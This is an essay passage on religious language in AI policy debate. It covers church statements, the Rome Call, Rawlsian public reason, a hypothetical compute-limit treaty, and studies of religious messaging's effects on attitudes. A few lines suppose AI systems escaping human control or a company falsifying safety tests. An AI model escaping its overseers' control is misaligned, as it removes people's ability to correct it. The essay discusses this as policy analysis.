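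In Britain, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, called for governments to have ultimate control over AI. He was giving his final speech after almost 13 years in the House of Lords, where some Church of England bishops sit. Mbah, in *Government must have ultimate control over AI, not tech companies, says bishop*, reported on 30 July 2026 that Croft worried about misinformation, mental health, jobs and the concentration of power, and said there was "simply no time for public trust and confidence to grow". He wanted a clear statement of national sovereignty over new technologies, with elected authorities rather than companies deciding how society uses AI, and closer cooperation between states.

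He needs both parts because Britain can decide whether its hospitals use an American model but has little control over how a company in California trains one. Croft and Kirill both want public authority to control AI, but Croft stresses elected governments, which voters can remove if they abuse that power. This is a better safeguard than the ruler's piety, though it does not fully answer Thiel's fear of a regulator that becomes too powerful.

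In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in opposing a ban on state regulation of AI, which the US Congress was considering as part of a large budget bill. The association's *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* argued that federal and state governments both have important roles in protecting citizens from harm. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had also objected, so the churches deserve only part of the credit. Members of the Episcopal Church had already proposed, in *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that their church support rules for AI that produces text and images.

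Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, supports a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its members follow the teaching of Nichiren, a thirteenth-century monk who believed he was living in a degenerate age, the Latter Day of the Law. They argue from the dignity of life and the danger of giving the decision to kill to something that can feel neither hesitation nor remorse, and do not present the weapons as a symptom of that age. Two popes have supported the same policy on Christian grounds.

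The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the widest agreement among religions on AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed at the Vatican in January 2023, and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the following year. In July 2024 leaders from many other traditions, including Buddhism, signed in Hiroshima, where the United States dropped an atomic bomb in 1945.

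The Rome Call starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than the Bible, which is probably why a rabbi, an imam, a Buddhist priest and a software company could all sign it. They didn't have to agree about whether AI is an idol, whether God gave people dominion or how history ends. But the Call also leaves the hard cases open, such as whether a company should stop training a model it cannot reliably control. It has no inspectors or penalties, so Microsoft and IBM judge for themselves whether their products meet its principles.

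## Can scripture serve as a reason for AI policy?

Unlike the Rome Call, which binds only its signatories, a law also binds people who reject the beliefs of those who passed it. Philosophers have therefore argued for decades over whether lawmakers may use the Bible to justify a law. Their arguments apply to AI policy with little change.

### Reasons that every citizen can weigh

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). He starts from the fact that free people disagree about religion and the meaning of life, yet share the power to coerce one another through law. He concludes that when the constitution or basic justice is at stake, citizens owe one another **public reasons**, which they can sincerely expect others to accept as free and equal people. It isn't enough for others to understand a reason. Michael Servetus, whom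 the authorities in Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand John Calvin's reasons for wanting him dead, but nobody could expect him to accept them.

Rawls lets people bring religious arguments into politics at any time, provided that "in due course" they also give public reasons strong enough to support the same policy. He calls this condition the proviso. A senator may cite the Good Samaritan in favour of foreign aid if she goes on to defend the aid in terms of justice or security. Rawls thinks the abolitionists and the leaders of the civil rights movement met the condition, however religious their speeches were, because their faith supported the basic values of the constitution. He doesn't say whether the public reasons are due the same day or years later, and leaves that to good sense.

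Rawls's duty to offer public reasons is moral, not legal, and it applies to judges, officials and candidates for office. He exempts the media and what he calls the background culture, which includes churches and universities. Pope Leo XIV can therefore write about Babel, and Peter Thiel can lecture on the Antichrist, without also giving reasons that people of other faiths or none could accept. Governor Wes Moore and Senator Josh Hawley do owe such reasons. Moore can easily give one, since citizens of any creed can see why people should control the systems that affect their lives. Hawley can give one for his bill to protect children from chatbots, but his view that work is a calling is harder to defend this way. Many citizens don't believe anyone has called them to their jobs, so he would have to rely on his research on work and happiness.

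Rawls treats secular philosophies as strictly as religious doctrines. A transhumanist gives no public reason by arguing that the government should fund merging people with machines because that is humanity's destiny. Neither does a utilitarian who would suspend civil liberties now for the sake of trillions of people who might live in the distant future. Rawls also assumes that citizens think of their society as continuing indefinitely, and he calls the idea that it will one day wind up its affairs "foreign to the conception of political society". He was discussing the family, but on his assumption a legislator may argue that an AI system could destroy the country but not that the last days have come.

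Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, argued more bluntly in "Religion as Conversation-Stopper" (1994) that people should keep religion out of policy debates because it ends discussion with outsiders. In his view, if a woman tells a religiously mixed group that she opposes abortion because God forbids it, she has told them something about her private life and left them with nothing to discuss. Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion, disagreed, arguing that the others can ask how she knows what God forbids, or why other believers read the same text differently.

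Rorty softened his position in 2003. He admitted he could find no principle that would let citizens quote Psalm 72 on helping the poor but stop them quoting Leviticus against homosexuality. He now objected to any bare appeal to authority, religious or not, and asked people to keep the conversation going as long as they could. Thiel's lectures fit this later view better than the earlier one. They prompted a lot of discussion, though much of it was about Thiel and the katechon, and little was about practical questions such as how to inspect data centres.

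### The burden on believers

The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued against Rawls in a 1997 debate with Robert Audi, who held a view close to Rawls's. Wolterstorff wrote that many believers think God requires them to base their political decisions on their faith, because they seek "wholeness, integrity, integration in their lives". He objected that the state promises them freedom of religion, then asks them to set their religion aside when they argue about justice. He would let even legislators argue from scripture before a vote, and would expect the losers to tolerate the result unless they found it appalling.

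Wolterstorff also thought it unfair that people spot a religious reason "from a mile away" but usually miss a sweeping secular view. For example, if a pastor testifies at a hearing on AI policy that God gave people dominion over machines, everyone in the room knows that he is relying on a creed. An executive who testifies that more intelligence is always good for the world is also relying on a creed, but the committee will probably take the claim for an economic forecast.

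In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) partly agreed with Wolterstorff. He accepted that a state that protects devout lives cannot demand that all its citizens justify their politics apart from their faith. Private citizens and churches may therefore use religious language even when they can find no other. But only secular reasons count beyond the "institutional threshold" that separates public debate from parliaments, courts and ministries. He would let the presiding officer of a parliament strike religious justifications from the record. Otherwise, he argued, a religious majority could impose laws for reasons that the minority has no way to assess. In the lecture version of the paper, he wrote that "majority rule turns into repression" when this happens.

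Habermas also asked more of secular citizens than Rawls had. He thought they should help believers translate religious claims, and should allow that such a claim might contain some truth. When Joseph Hutchinson tells his congregation that "AI wants to be God", an engineer who merely laughs fails in this duty. She could instead ask whether he means that people are handing their judgement to a system that is accountable to nobody, a concern that a congressional committee could discuss.

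Religious claims lose some of their meaning when put in liberal terms, even when both sides try to preserve it. First Things' *Liberalism's Religion Problem* gives the example of Fannie Lou Hamer, who campaigned for black voting rights in Mississippi and spoke in openly religious terms. The politicians who dealt with her could accept only the demands they could justify in liberal terms, and could barely acknowledge the rest. At the 1964 Democratic convention, she told Hubert Humphrey that she wanted the beginning of a new kingdom on earth, while the party offered her delegation two seats.

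An essay from the ERLC, the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, argues that public reason is itself a comprehensive doctrine with its own dogma. That is partly true. Rawls assumes that citizens are free and equal, which a theocrat would deny, and he openly declines to engage with people who want to enforce the whole truth through politics. His standard for public reasons is also hard to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes it as a middle ground between consent and truth. If everyone had to consent, one stubborn citizen could veto any law, and if a reason only had to be true, each side would claim that its own reasons were true. But public reason asks citizens to agree on much less than any religion does, because it takes no position on God or on how to live well.

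### What a calculation leaves out

The best argument for hearing religious voices on AI is that they name things of value that cost-benefit analysis misses. The analyst adds up what people gain and lose, usually in money, and recommends the option with the largest net gain.

A parole board might use software that predicts reoffending better than any judge. If the board judges its decisions by how well they match the software's predictions, every act of mercy counts as an error, because mercy means treating someone better than his record warrants. Similarly, a care home might replace its night staff with a talking machine. If the residents are just as content and the home saves money, an analyst will approve. Someone who believes that God made the residents in his image can object that other people owe them company, whether or not the residents notice the difference.

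The Sabbath is the clearest biblical example of a limit. In Deuteronomy 5, Moses tells the Israelites to rest every seventh day and to let their servants rest too, because the Israelites were once slaves in Egypt. The commandment applies even though employers would often gain more than they lost by keeping everyone working. A similar rule for AI, such as a fixed interval between generations of models, would apply even in years when nobody could show that going faster was dangerous.

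Secular people can also name these goods. Immanuel Kant based dignity on reason, and trade unions won shorter working weeks with both religious and secular arguments. Habermas claimed only that religious traditions are especially good at expressing moral intuitions about vulnerable forms of communal life, and that philosophers have often borrowed from them. Solidarity, for example, began as a Roman concept and took on Jewish and Christian meanings. A sermon can persuade a care worker that residents deserve human company, and she can then defend the idea to her atheist manager in secular terms.

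### Accusation and deliberation

Cathleen Kaveny, who teaches law and theology at Boston College, is more concerned with how people use scripture than with whether they cite it. In *Prophecy without Contempt* (2016), she distinguishes practical deliberation, in which people weigh reasons and details and assume their opponents may be partly right, from prophetic indictment, in which a speaker accuses others of breaking a fundamental law, in the manner of the Hebrew prophets. According to BC Law Magazine's *Putting Prophetic Rhetoric in Its Place* (2018), Kaveny thinks deliberation should be the normal mode of politics and indictment a last resort.

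In the talk published as Kaveny and Stricherz (2016), *Prophecy Without Contempt*, Kaveny recalls watching Catholics and evangelicals fall out over the 2004 American presidential election. Even people who largely agreed about the morality of abortion, she says, saw those who voted the other way as working to destroy the nation's basic values rather than as mistaken in good faith.

Kaveny argues that indictment is sometimes necessary, when a mistake is so basic that it "threatens to undermine the very possibility of moral and political reasoning" (quoted in Fea 2021). She calls it "moral chemotherapy", according to Reading Religion's review of *Prophecy without Contempt*, and it can kill the patient as surely as the cancer can. Commonweal explains that her guidelines draw partly on just-war theory and on the ethics of prosecutors. A just war must be a last resort, and a prosecutor needs evidence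 against the particular person accused.

Thiel's description of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg as legionnaires of the Antichrist fails both tests. All three state their views in public, where anyone can answer them, so ordinary argument hasn't broken down. Indictment would be easier to justify if the target were a company that had falsified its safety tests, because regulators, journalists and the company's own staff would be reasoning from false information.

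Kaveny's account also helps explain why such accusations often fail to persuade. A **jeremiad** is a speech that condemns a people for breaking its covenant and calls them back to it. Puritan preachers delivered jeremiads to congregations that had sworn the covenant. Contending Modernities' *Indictment and Deliberation in Late Modernity* summarizes her history as showing that the form was later used outside that setting. A modern speaker who accuses an AI company of breaking a covenant has to explain when the company agreed to one.

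Kaveny recommends the book of Jonah to would-be prophets. Jonah warns the city of Nineveh that it will fall, the people repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious that his prediction has failed. People who predict an AI catastrophe, or a tyranny that grows out of AI regulation, should hope to be wrong. The ethicist James Childress, in *Prophecy Without Contempt: Metaphors, Imagination, and Evaluative Criteria* (2018), finds Kaveny's metaphors inadequate and argues that prophets also help people imagine alternatives. Leo's use of Nehemiah is closer to that than to an indictment, since most of it is about how to divide the work.

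### A treaty read through five framings

A hypothetical treaty can show how much guidance the scriptural framings give. Suppose the United States, China and forty other countries draft a treaty that bars anyone on their territory from training a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless an international inspectorate approves. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to reach that limit, so inspectors would have time to notice. Members may not sell advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. The treaty expires after ten years unless members renew it.

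| Framing | Argument for signing | Argument against signing |
|---|---|---|
| Babel as a warning against concentrated power | The limit stops a few companies from building something that nobody else can check | Companies that trained their largest models before the limit keep their lead |
| Babel as a warning against one world authority | The members remain separate states and can let the treaty lapse | One inspectorate decides for everyone, and the chip ban punishes countries that stay out |
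| "Peace and safety" | Companies that call their models safe are the complacent people Paul warned about | Fear of catastrophe leads people to accept a single ruler |
| Blessing and curse | Restraint is the condition of the blessing | New medicines are the blessing, and delay forfeits them |
| Dominion | People must stay in control of what they make | God told people to subdue the earth, and invention is part of that |

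Babel mostly supports the treaty if read as a warning against concentrated power, and mostly counts against it if read as a warning against world authority. In both cases the opposite argument could be met by better drafting, such as making the leading companies open their existing models to inspection or creating two rival inspectorates instead of one. The other three framings can go either way. A campaigner against complacent companies can use "peace and safety" at least as well as Thiel can. A speaker who offers a blessing and a curse still has to say which conduct earns which. Dominion supports the treaty if the main danger is that AI escapes human control, and counts against it if the main danger is that people leave useful things undiscovered.

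Someone who accepts both readings of Babel has to decide whether a handful of companies or one inspectorate is the greater danger, and won't find the answer in Genesis 11. Religious communities have ways of settling what a text means, but these work only within each community. Catholics can look to the pope and the bishops, and Jews to centuries of rabbinic argument. Thiel doesn't have to accept Leo's reading because he is a Protestant, and the Chinese delegation represents an officially atheist party, so it has no obligation to accept any religious reading.

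Secular language has a similar problem, since people can argue for or against this treaty in the name of freedom. Rawls admits that public reason can end in a stand-off. He offers a modest procedure for such cases, in which citizens vote for the ordering of political values they sincerely find most reasonable and accept the result as legitimate even if they think it mistaken.

Habermas identified a more practical difference. People can compromise over money, security or leisure because these come in amounts, but rival believers cannot compromise over salvation. A delegate who finds a limit of 10^27 operations too strict can propose three times as many, and one who fears that inspectors will abuse their power can ask for a court to review their decisions. But a delegate who believes that the inspectorate is the throne of the Antichrist cannot propose an amendment that would make it acceptable.

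Scripture could still affect whether the US joins a treaty, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent and many senators are devout. A diplomat who isn't religious might want to show them that Genesis supports the treaty's limits on AI. Rawls uses the term **conjecture** for arguing from what one takes to be other people's beliefs. He allows it if the diplomat openly admits to not sharing the premise, since otherwise the diplomat would be manipulating the senators.

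### Two claims in secular terms

#### Leo's Babel

Leo claims that people who develop AI out of self-affirmation are building a new Tower of Babel. He does some of the translation himself. The literary scholar John Plotz, in *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), quotes the encyclical's observation that private companies drive AI's development with resources that "surpass those of many Governments", and its call for regulatory tools to curb the "distorting effects of technological power". A secular version of the whole claim might run: *a few companies control the development of AI, most governments cannot check them, and unless the law intervenes their decisions will harm people who have no say.*

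Researchers could test most of that by comparing the companies' research spending with national science budgets and counting the governments whose own staff can examine a leading model before release. They could also check whether harms are worse in countries with weak regulators. If dozens of governments proved able to stop a release, and companies obeyed them, the claim would be much weaker.

The secular translation loses the charge of idolatry. In Leo's account, the builders would be wrong even if the tower stood and everyone in the city ate well, because they would be living for efficiency instead of for God and one another. The secular version gives no reason to object to a kind monopoly that pays good wages. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power is a wrong in itself, however gently that person uses it. His argument gives a secular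 critic grounds to object to the monopoly's power, but not to what people in the city love.

#### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel claims that people who press for worldwide limits on AI are helping to bring the Antichrist to power. In secular terms, the claim is that people who fear a global catastrophe will support an international body to prevent it, and that this body will acquire powers far beyond its purpose that nobody can take away. Surveys and experiments can show whether frightened people favour such bodies, and the history of existing ones can show whether their powers grow and whether members can leave.

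The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gives some support to Thiel's view. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a new agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared. Its powers grew because of a scare, as he would predict. But so far the agency has had too little power over a determined state, rather than too much. Each state could decide whether to accept the new agreement, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced the next year that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and went on to build nuclear weapons.

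Thiel's argument loses its absolute stakes when put in secular terms. If the danger is a permanent tyranny with some probability, people can weigh it against the probability of an AI catastrophe and accept a little more of one risk to reduce the other. The religious version rules out that trade, and Thiel might well answer that willingness to make it is how the Antichrist gains power. The secular version also has trouble accounting for deception, since Solovyov's villain is dangerous because he seems good. It can still support a weaker, testable claim that journalists and legislators look less closely at bodies with humanitarian aims.

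The accusation against particular people also disappears. "Legionnaire of the Antichrist" becomes "someone who underestimates how far an inspectorate's powers will spread", a charge Bostrom could answer by drafting a clause that limits those powers.

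## Does religious language change what people think about AI?

Arguments over whether leaders should use scripture when talking about AI usually assume that it affects listeners. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by comparing people's responses to religious and secular versions of the same message about AI. Any conclusion about its effect must therefore be inferred from studies of related cases, including a pope's letter on climate change, religious messages about other political subjects, and secular warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

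Religious language could draw **attention** to a subject. It could win **agreement**, moving the average listener towards the speaker's view. It could also cause **polarisation**, pushing listeners further apart. Researchers who look only at averages can easily miss polarisation. Suppose 100 people all rate the need for AI regulation at 50 out of 100, and a sermon raises half of the ratings to 60 and lowers the rest to 40. The average is still 50, although every rating has changed.

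### The pope's letter on the climate

Pope Francis released *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015. It is the closest precedent for Leo XIV's letter on AI, because in both a pope made a moral appeal about a technical subject in which companies and governments had strong interests. Several teams of American researchers ran surveys around the time of its release.

Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change got less attention than the press coverage might suggest. A month after its release, fewer than one in three Americans and 40 per cent of Catholics knew of Francis's efforts on global warming, according to *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015). Of the Catholics who knew, only 23 per cent had heard about the encyclical at Mass, or about 9 per cent of all Catholics. Very few Americans thought of global warming as a religious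 issue, although most thought it appropriate for the pope to take a position on it.

Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, looked for agreement and polarisation in telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, about half of them interviewed just before the release of Pope Francis's encyclical and half in the two weeks after. They combined three questions into an index of concern about climate change. On average, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned than those who hadn't. But liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated Francis as less credible on climate change, which let them keep both their politics and their religion.

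Li and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are small and that the encyclical may not have caused them. People with strong views on climate change follow the news about it, so they were more likely to hear of the encyclical. To check this, the researchers interviewed 602 people both before and after the release. The 175 who learned of the encyclical in between did not become significantly more polarised, and their earlier level of concern strongly predicted their later one. That group may have been too small to detect a small effect. Fewer than 8 per cent of the people the interviewers tried to reach through random dialling took part, which is another reason for caution.

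Other researchers found that opinion moved towards the pope's position. *The Francis Effect* (2015), a report from George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication, compares surveys of the same Americans in spring and in October, after Francis had visited the United States. Commonweal gives the sample as 905 people. National Catholic Reporter reported that the share concerned about global warming rose by 8 percentage points among all Americans and 11 among Catholics. One in six Americans and one in three Catholics said Francis had influenced their views, and about half of those said they had become more concerned.

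But everyone in that survey lived through the same six months, so the researchers had no comparison group that the pope had not reached. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. Only about one respondent in twenty reported a change of view on global warming over the past year, which is hard to reconcile with an 8-point rise in concern. In a separate poll of 911 adults that September, also described by National Catholic Reporter, 15 per cent said the encyclical had made them more convinced that the world was warming and that people needed to act, while 3 per cent said it had made them less convinced. Barry Rabe, who helped run the poll, thought the ratio unusually high for a single public figure. He also credited drought and the weather for that year's rise in belief in global warming.

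In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) compared survey data from before and after the letter to test whether a leader changes people's factual or moral beliefs. According to America Magazine, they found that churchgoing Catholics became more likely to believe both that people cause climate change and that there is a moral duty to act. Li and colleagues had grouped all Catholics together, including those who rarely go to Mass, so they could have missed a change among the most regular churchgoers.

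Random assignment is needed to separate the pope's influence from that of the news and the weather. In an experiment with a national sample of 1,212 American adults, a brief exposure to Pope Francis made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. Democrats, but not Republicans, also felt more personally responsible for causing and reducing it. About 44 per cent of the sample knew nothing of Francis's views. The effects were stronger among the rest, which suggests that the exposure mostly reminded people of what they had already heard. The experiment does not show how long the effects lasted or whether they changed anyone's vote.

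These results conflict less than they seem to. A reminder of the pope can lead a Republican to call climate change a moral issue, even if a summer of partisan argument about the pope leaves the same person no more worried about it. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center concluded in 2017 that the encyclical's influence depended on how credible people found Francis, and that liberals tended to find him more credible than conservatives did.

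#### How far the precedent applies to AI

By 2015 Americans had long been divided by party over climate change. Before the encyclical, 62 per cent of Catholic Democrats and 24 per cent of Catholic Republicans believed that people were causing it. Party lines on AI are much less settled. For example, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic governor Wes Moore both want to regulate it. A pope who speaks about AI should therefore meet less partisan resistance.

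That advantage may not last. Li and colleagues explain the polarisation over *Laudato si'* partly by the reaction of conservative politicians and commentators, some of whom attacked the letter before it was published. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from his pope. Leo has already contradicted Donald Trump on whether fears of rogue AI are "fake news". If more such exchanges follow, Americans may learn which view of AI belongs to their party, and Leo's support for regulation could put some Republicans off it, however persuasive his argument is.

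### Religious messages on other subjects

Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, give the best general evidence. They reanalysed the original data from 43 randomised studies using a single method. The studies covered subjects such as immigration, health care, violence and the environment, but not AI. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 100. On a five-step question, a one-point effect is equivalent to roughly one person in 25 moving up a step.

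| Comparison | Number of estimates | Average effect (points) | Standard error | Variation between studies (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message and no relevant message | 36 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Religious message and similar secular message | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Religious leader's endorsement and no such endorsement | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

None of the averages differs reliably from zero. The second row is the most relevant to AI because it isolates the effect of the religious content. In these studies, for example, some participants read a biblical appeal for charity and others read an appeal to common humanity. The religious version did about one point better on average, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one point worse to three points better.

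The effects behind these averages differed between settings. In India, a Hindu message against sectarianism shifted people's views by 11 points, and in Nigeria, a religious message about forgiveness raised support for taking back former combatants by 10 points. Many other messages had no measurable effect, and Sarkar and Coppock say they don't know why. They found that messages resembling real sermons or statements did about 3 points better than short, artificial ones, but they noticed this only after seeing the results and give it little weight. Messages that dwelt on their religious foundations did no better than others.

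Sarkar and Coppock found almost no sign that religious messages work best on believers, though many scholars had expected this. They made 66 comparisons, either between members of the relevant faith and outsiders or between more and less religious members, and only three showed a significant difference. This counts against both the hope that scripture gives a leader special influence over believers and the fear that it repels everyone else. Li and colleagues similarly found that Catholics and non-Catholics responded to the encyclical in much the same way, and that responses divided along political lines.

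Researchers in this field had given a rosier impression, claiming a positive effect in 64 per cent of their abstracts, partly because they tend to report the comparisons that worked. But Sarkar and Coppock's evidence has gaps. Nearly all the Christian messages were tested in the United States or sub-Saharan Africa, and the experiments were mostly "light touch", closer to reading a newspaper than to belonging to a church. A pastor who discusses AI every month for five years might have an effect that no survey experiment could detect.

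Attitudes may also be harder to change than behaviour. Sarkar and Coppock mention an experiment by Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi in which a religious endorsement raised charitable donations by 38 points. None of the endorsements in Sarkar and Coppock's table changed political opinions by nearly as much. Religious authority may therefore help a leader more in getting people to do something specific, such as attend a hearing on a data centre, than in changing their opinion of AI.

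### Warnings of catastrophe

Apocalyptic language could draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, even if it persuades nobody. People have made this complaint about secular warnings of extinction, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described immediate harms such as bias, or described its benefits.

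In Hoes and Gilardi's study, reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. So, at least in the minutes after reading a headline, worry about one danger doesn't reduce worry about another. The study did not test whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms in a Senate committee, which has a limited number of hearing days, or on a newspaper's front page. Its headlines were also secular. An extinction warning is a forecast, whereas someone who says that AI regulators serve the Antichrist, as Peter Thiel does, also tells readers whom to blame. That could change which harms they notice.

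Worry does not necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see their own place in the story. Concern rises when the subject is more personal, such as job loss or damage to relationships or mental health.

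Religious speakers might overcome some of these obstacles. Congregations are used to talking about death, and the covenant that Hawley invokes gives each listener a part in the story. But this is a guess, and religious language could also make the problem worse, because people who find extinction too remote to think about may find a beast with seven heads even more remote.

### Reminders of God and trust in machines

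A speaker who mentions God when discussing AI might affect how people treat AI without making any argument about it. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments (with plans published before data collection) involving 2,462 people. After thinking about God, participants were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters from films and food to mutual funds and dental treatment. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so human advice seems less special.

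The finding that thinking about God makes people more accepting of AI in decision-making did not replicate. Had it held up, a sermon against worshipping AI could have made the congregation trust AI more. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, reran the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as a failure, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.03 for the studies it lists. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

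Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot explain why the results differ. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest that participants may have differed in how properly they did the task meant to make them think of God, or in what they already thought of AI. The second explanation is plausible because attitudes to AI changed quickly in those years. If it is right, the effect is too fragile to predict how a real audience will respond. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports that a related claim, that reminders of God make people take more risks, also failed in two large replications.

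Conversely, reading about AI may change what people think about religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, researchers had 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. This gives a little support to Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI will weaken religion, though the experiment tested only a temporary change. A pastor who spends a sermon describing what AI can do might unintentionally have the same effect.

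### People who expect the end of the world

Apocalyptic language reaches many people who already think in those terms. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime.

Besides timing, the questionnaire covers whether humans will cause the end, whether God or another supernatural power will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. One kind was technological and included unregulated AI, so roughly 280 people answered about that kind. They rated how serious the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures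 against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more serious, and those who thought it was near also supported stronger action. People who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. Petrova (2026) adds in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that these patterns held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The researchers were puzzled that people who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action.

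"Apocalyptic" therefore covers beliefs that have opposite associations with support for action. When Joseph Hutchinson warns his church that "AI wants to be God", one listener may conclude that reckless companies are bringing on a disaster, a belief associated with support for action in Billet's data. Another may conclude that God is bringing history to its appointed end, a belief associated with less support. Many people believe both. In a 2014 survey cited by Li and colleagues, 77 per cent of evangelical Protestants blamed natural disasters on the biblical end times and 49 per cent blamed climate change, so at least a quarter blamed both.

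Billet and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held, and those beliefs may not cause the attitudes. Someone with an anxious temperament could both expect the end and favour drastic measures, although the researchers controlled for neuroticism. They also did not test whether a speech can move a person from expecting a divine end to expecting a human one. If a speech can, a message that does so is probably the most useful one a religious leader could give to people who expect the last days. The Southern Baptists' resolution on AI, which says that God will end the world in his own time, could have the opposite effect, even though it calls for careful regulation.

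### What believers already think of AI

Polls can show what audiences already think about AI, but not how a speech changes their views. In a 2023 survey by the Christian pollster Barna, reported by Fox News, 28 per cent of American Christians were hopeful about AI, compared with 39 per cent of non-Christians. The American Bible Society surveyed 2,506 adults in January 2024 and found practising Christians more sceptical of AI than the general public, according to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public*. More recently, three in five Protestant churchgoers said they were worried about AI's influence on Christianity (SharperIron's *Over 60% of churchgoers worried about AI's influence on Christianity, survey shows*).

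Yet in another Barna survey, 54 per cent of practising Christians said they would trust AI at least somewhat on having a sense of meaning or purpose, 48 per cent on growing spiritually, and 62 per cent on achieving financial stability, according to 99.5 The Word's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds*. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) argues that religion may even make people more open to moral advice from AI. Someone who fears what AI will do to the Church can still ask a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, so a poll on attitudes to AI may miss the behaviour that worries clergy most.

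The reasons believers are sceptical of AI affect which religious language might influence them. *God or the machine* (2026) linked stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes to AI and, in a sample of 411 religious Americans, examined possible explanations, including the belief that God made people in his image and a dislike of "playing God". Sarkar and Coppock describe how a message could draw on such beliefs, using a common model of survey answers in which people call to mind a few considerations and average them, giving more weight to the ones that stand out. A message can add a consideration or increase the weight of one already there. A theologian such as Vinay Samuel, who warns against playing God, would mostly increase the weight of that concern for listeners who already have it, and might introduce it to others.

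Religious people also don't all draw the same policy conclusions from their faith. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers surveys about possible future AI that has subjective experiences. More religious members of the public were more likely to favour regulating or banning such systems now, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. Occupation, or whatever leads a believer to take up AI research, seems to matter as much here as belief.

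### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the effect of religious framing directly by writing several versions of one policy message about AI and randomly assigning each person to read one. The message might ask the government to require outside inspectors to approve the most capable AI systems before release. There could be four versions, one scriptural, one apocalyptic, one calm and secular, and one secular but about catastrophe. The last is needed because the apocalyptic version is both religious and frightening, so comparing it only with the calm secular version wouldn't show which feature made the difference. The wordings below are invented.

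| | Responsibility | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Secular** | "Builders who let nobody check their work have often left others to pay for the collapse. These companies need inspectors." | "These systems could escape control and kill us all. These companies need inspectors." |
| **Religious** | "The builders of Babel answered to nobody, but Nehemiah's families built where their neighbours could see. These companies need inspectors." | "Revelation warns of a beast that deceives the whole world, and it is being built now. These companies need inspectors." |

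A fifth group would read something unrelated, such as a weather report. Sarkar and Coppock recommend such a comparison because experimenters who only compare religious messages with one another cannot tell whether any of them works. They also advise against leaving out people of other faiths or none. The sample should include churchgoers, people who are religious in name only and people with no religion, with Democrats and Republicans among each, since the climate studies suggest that party may matter more than faith.

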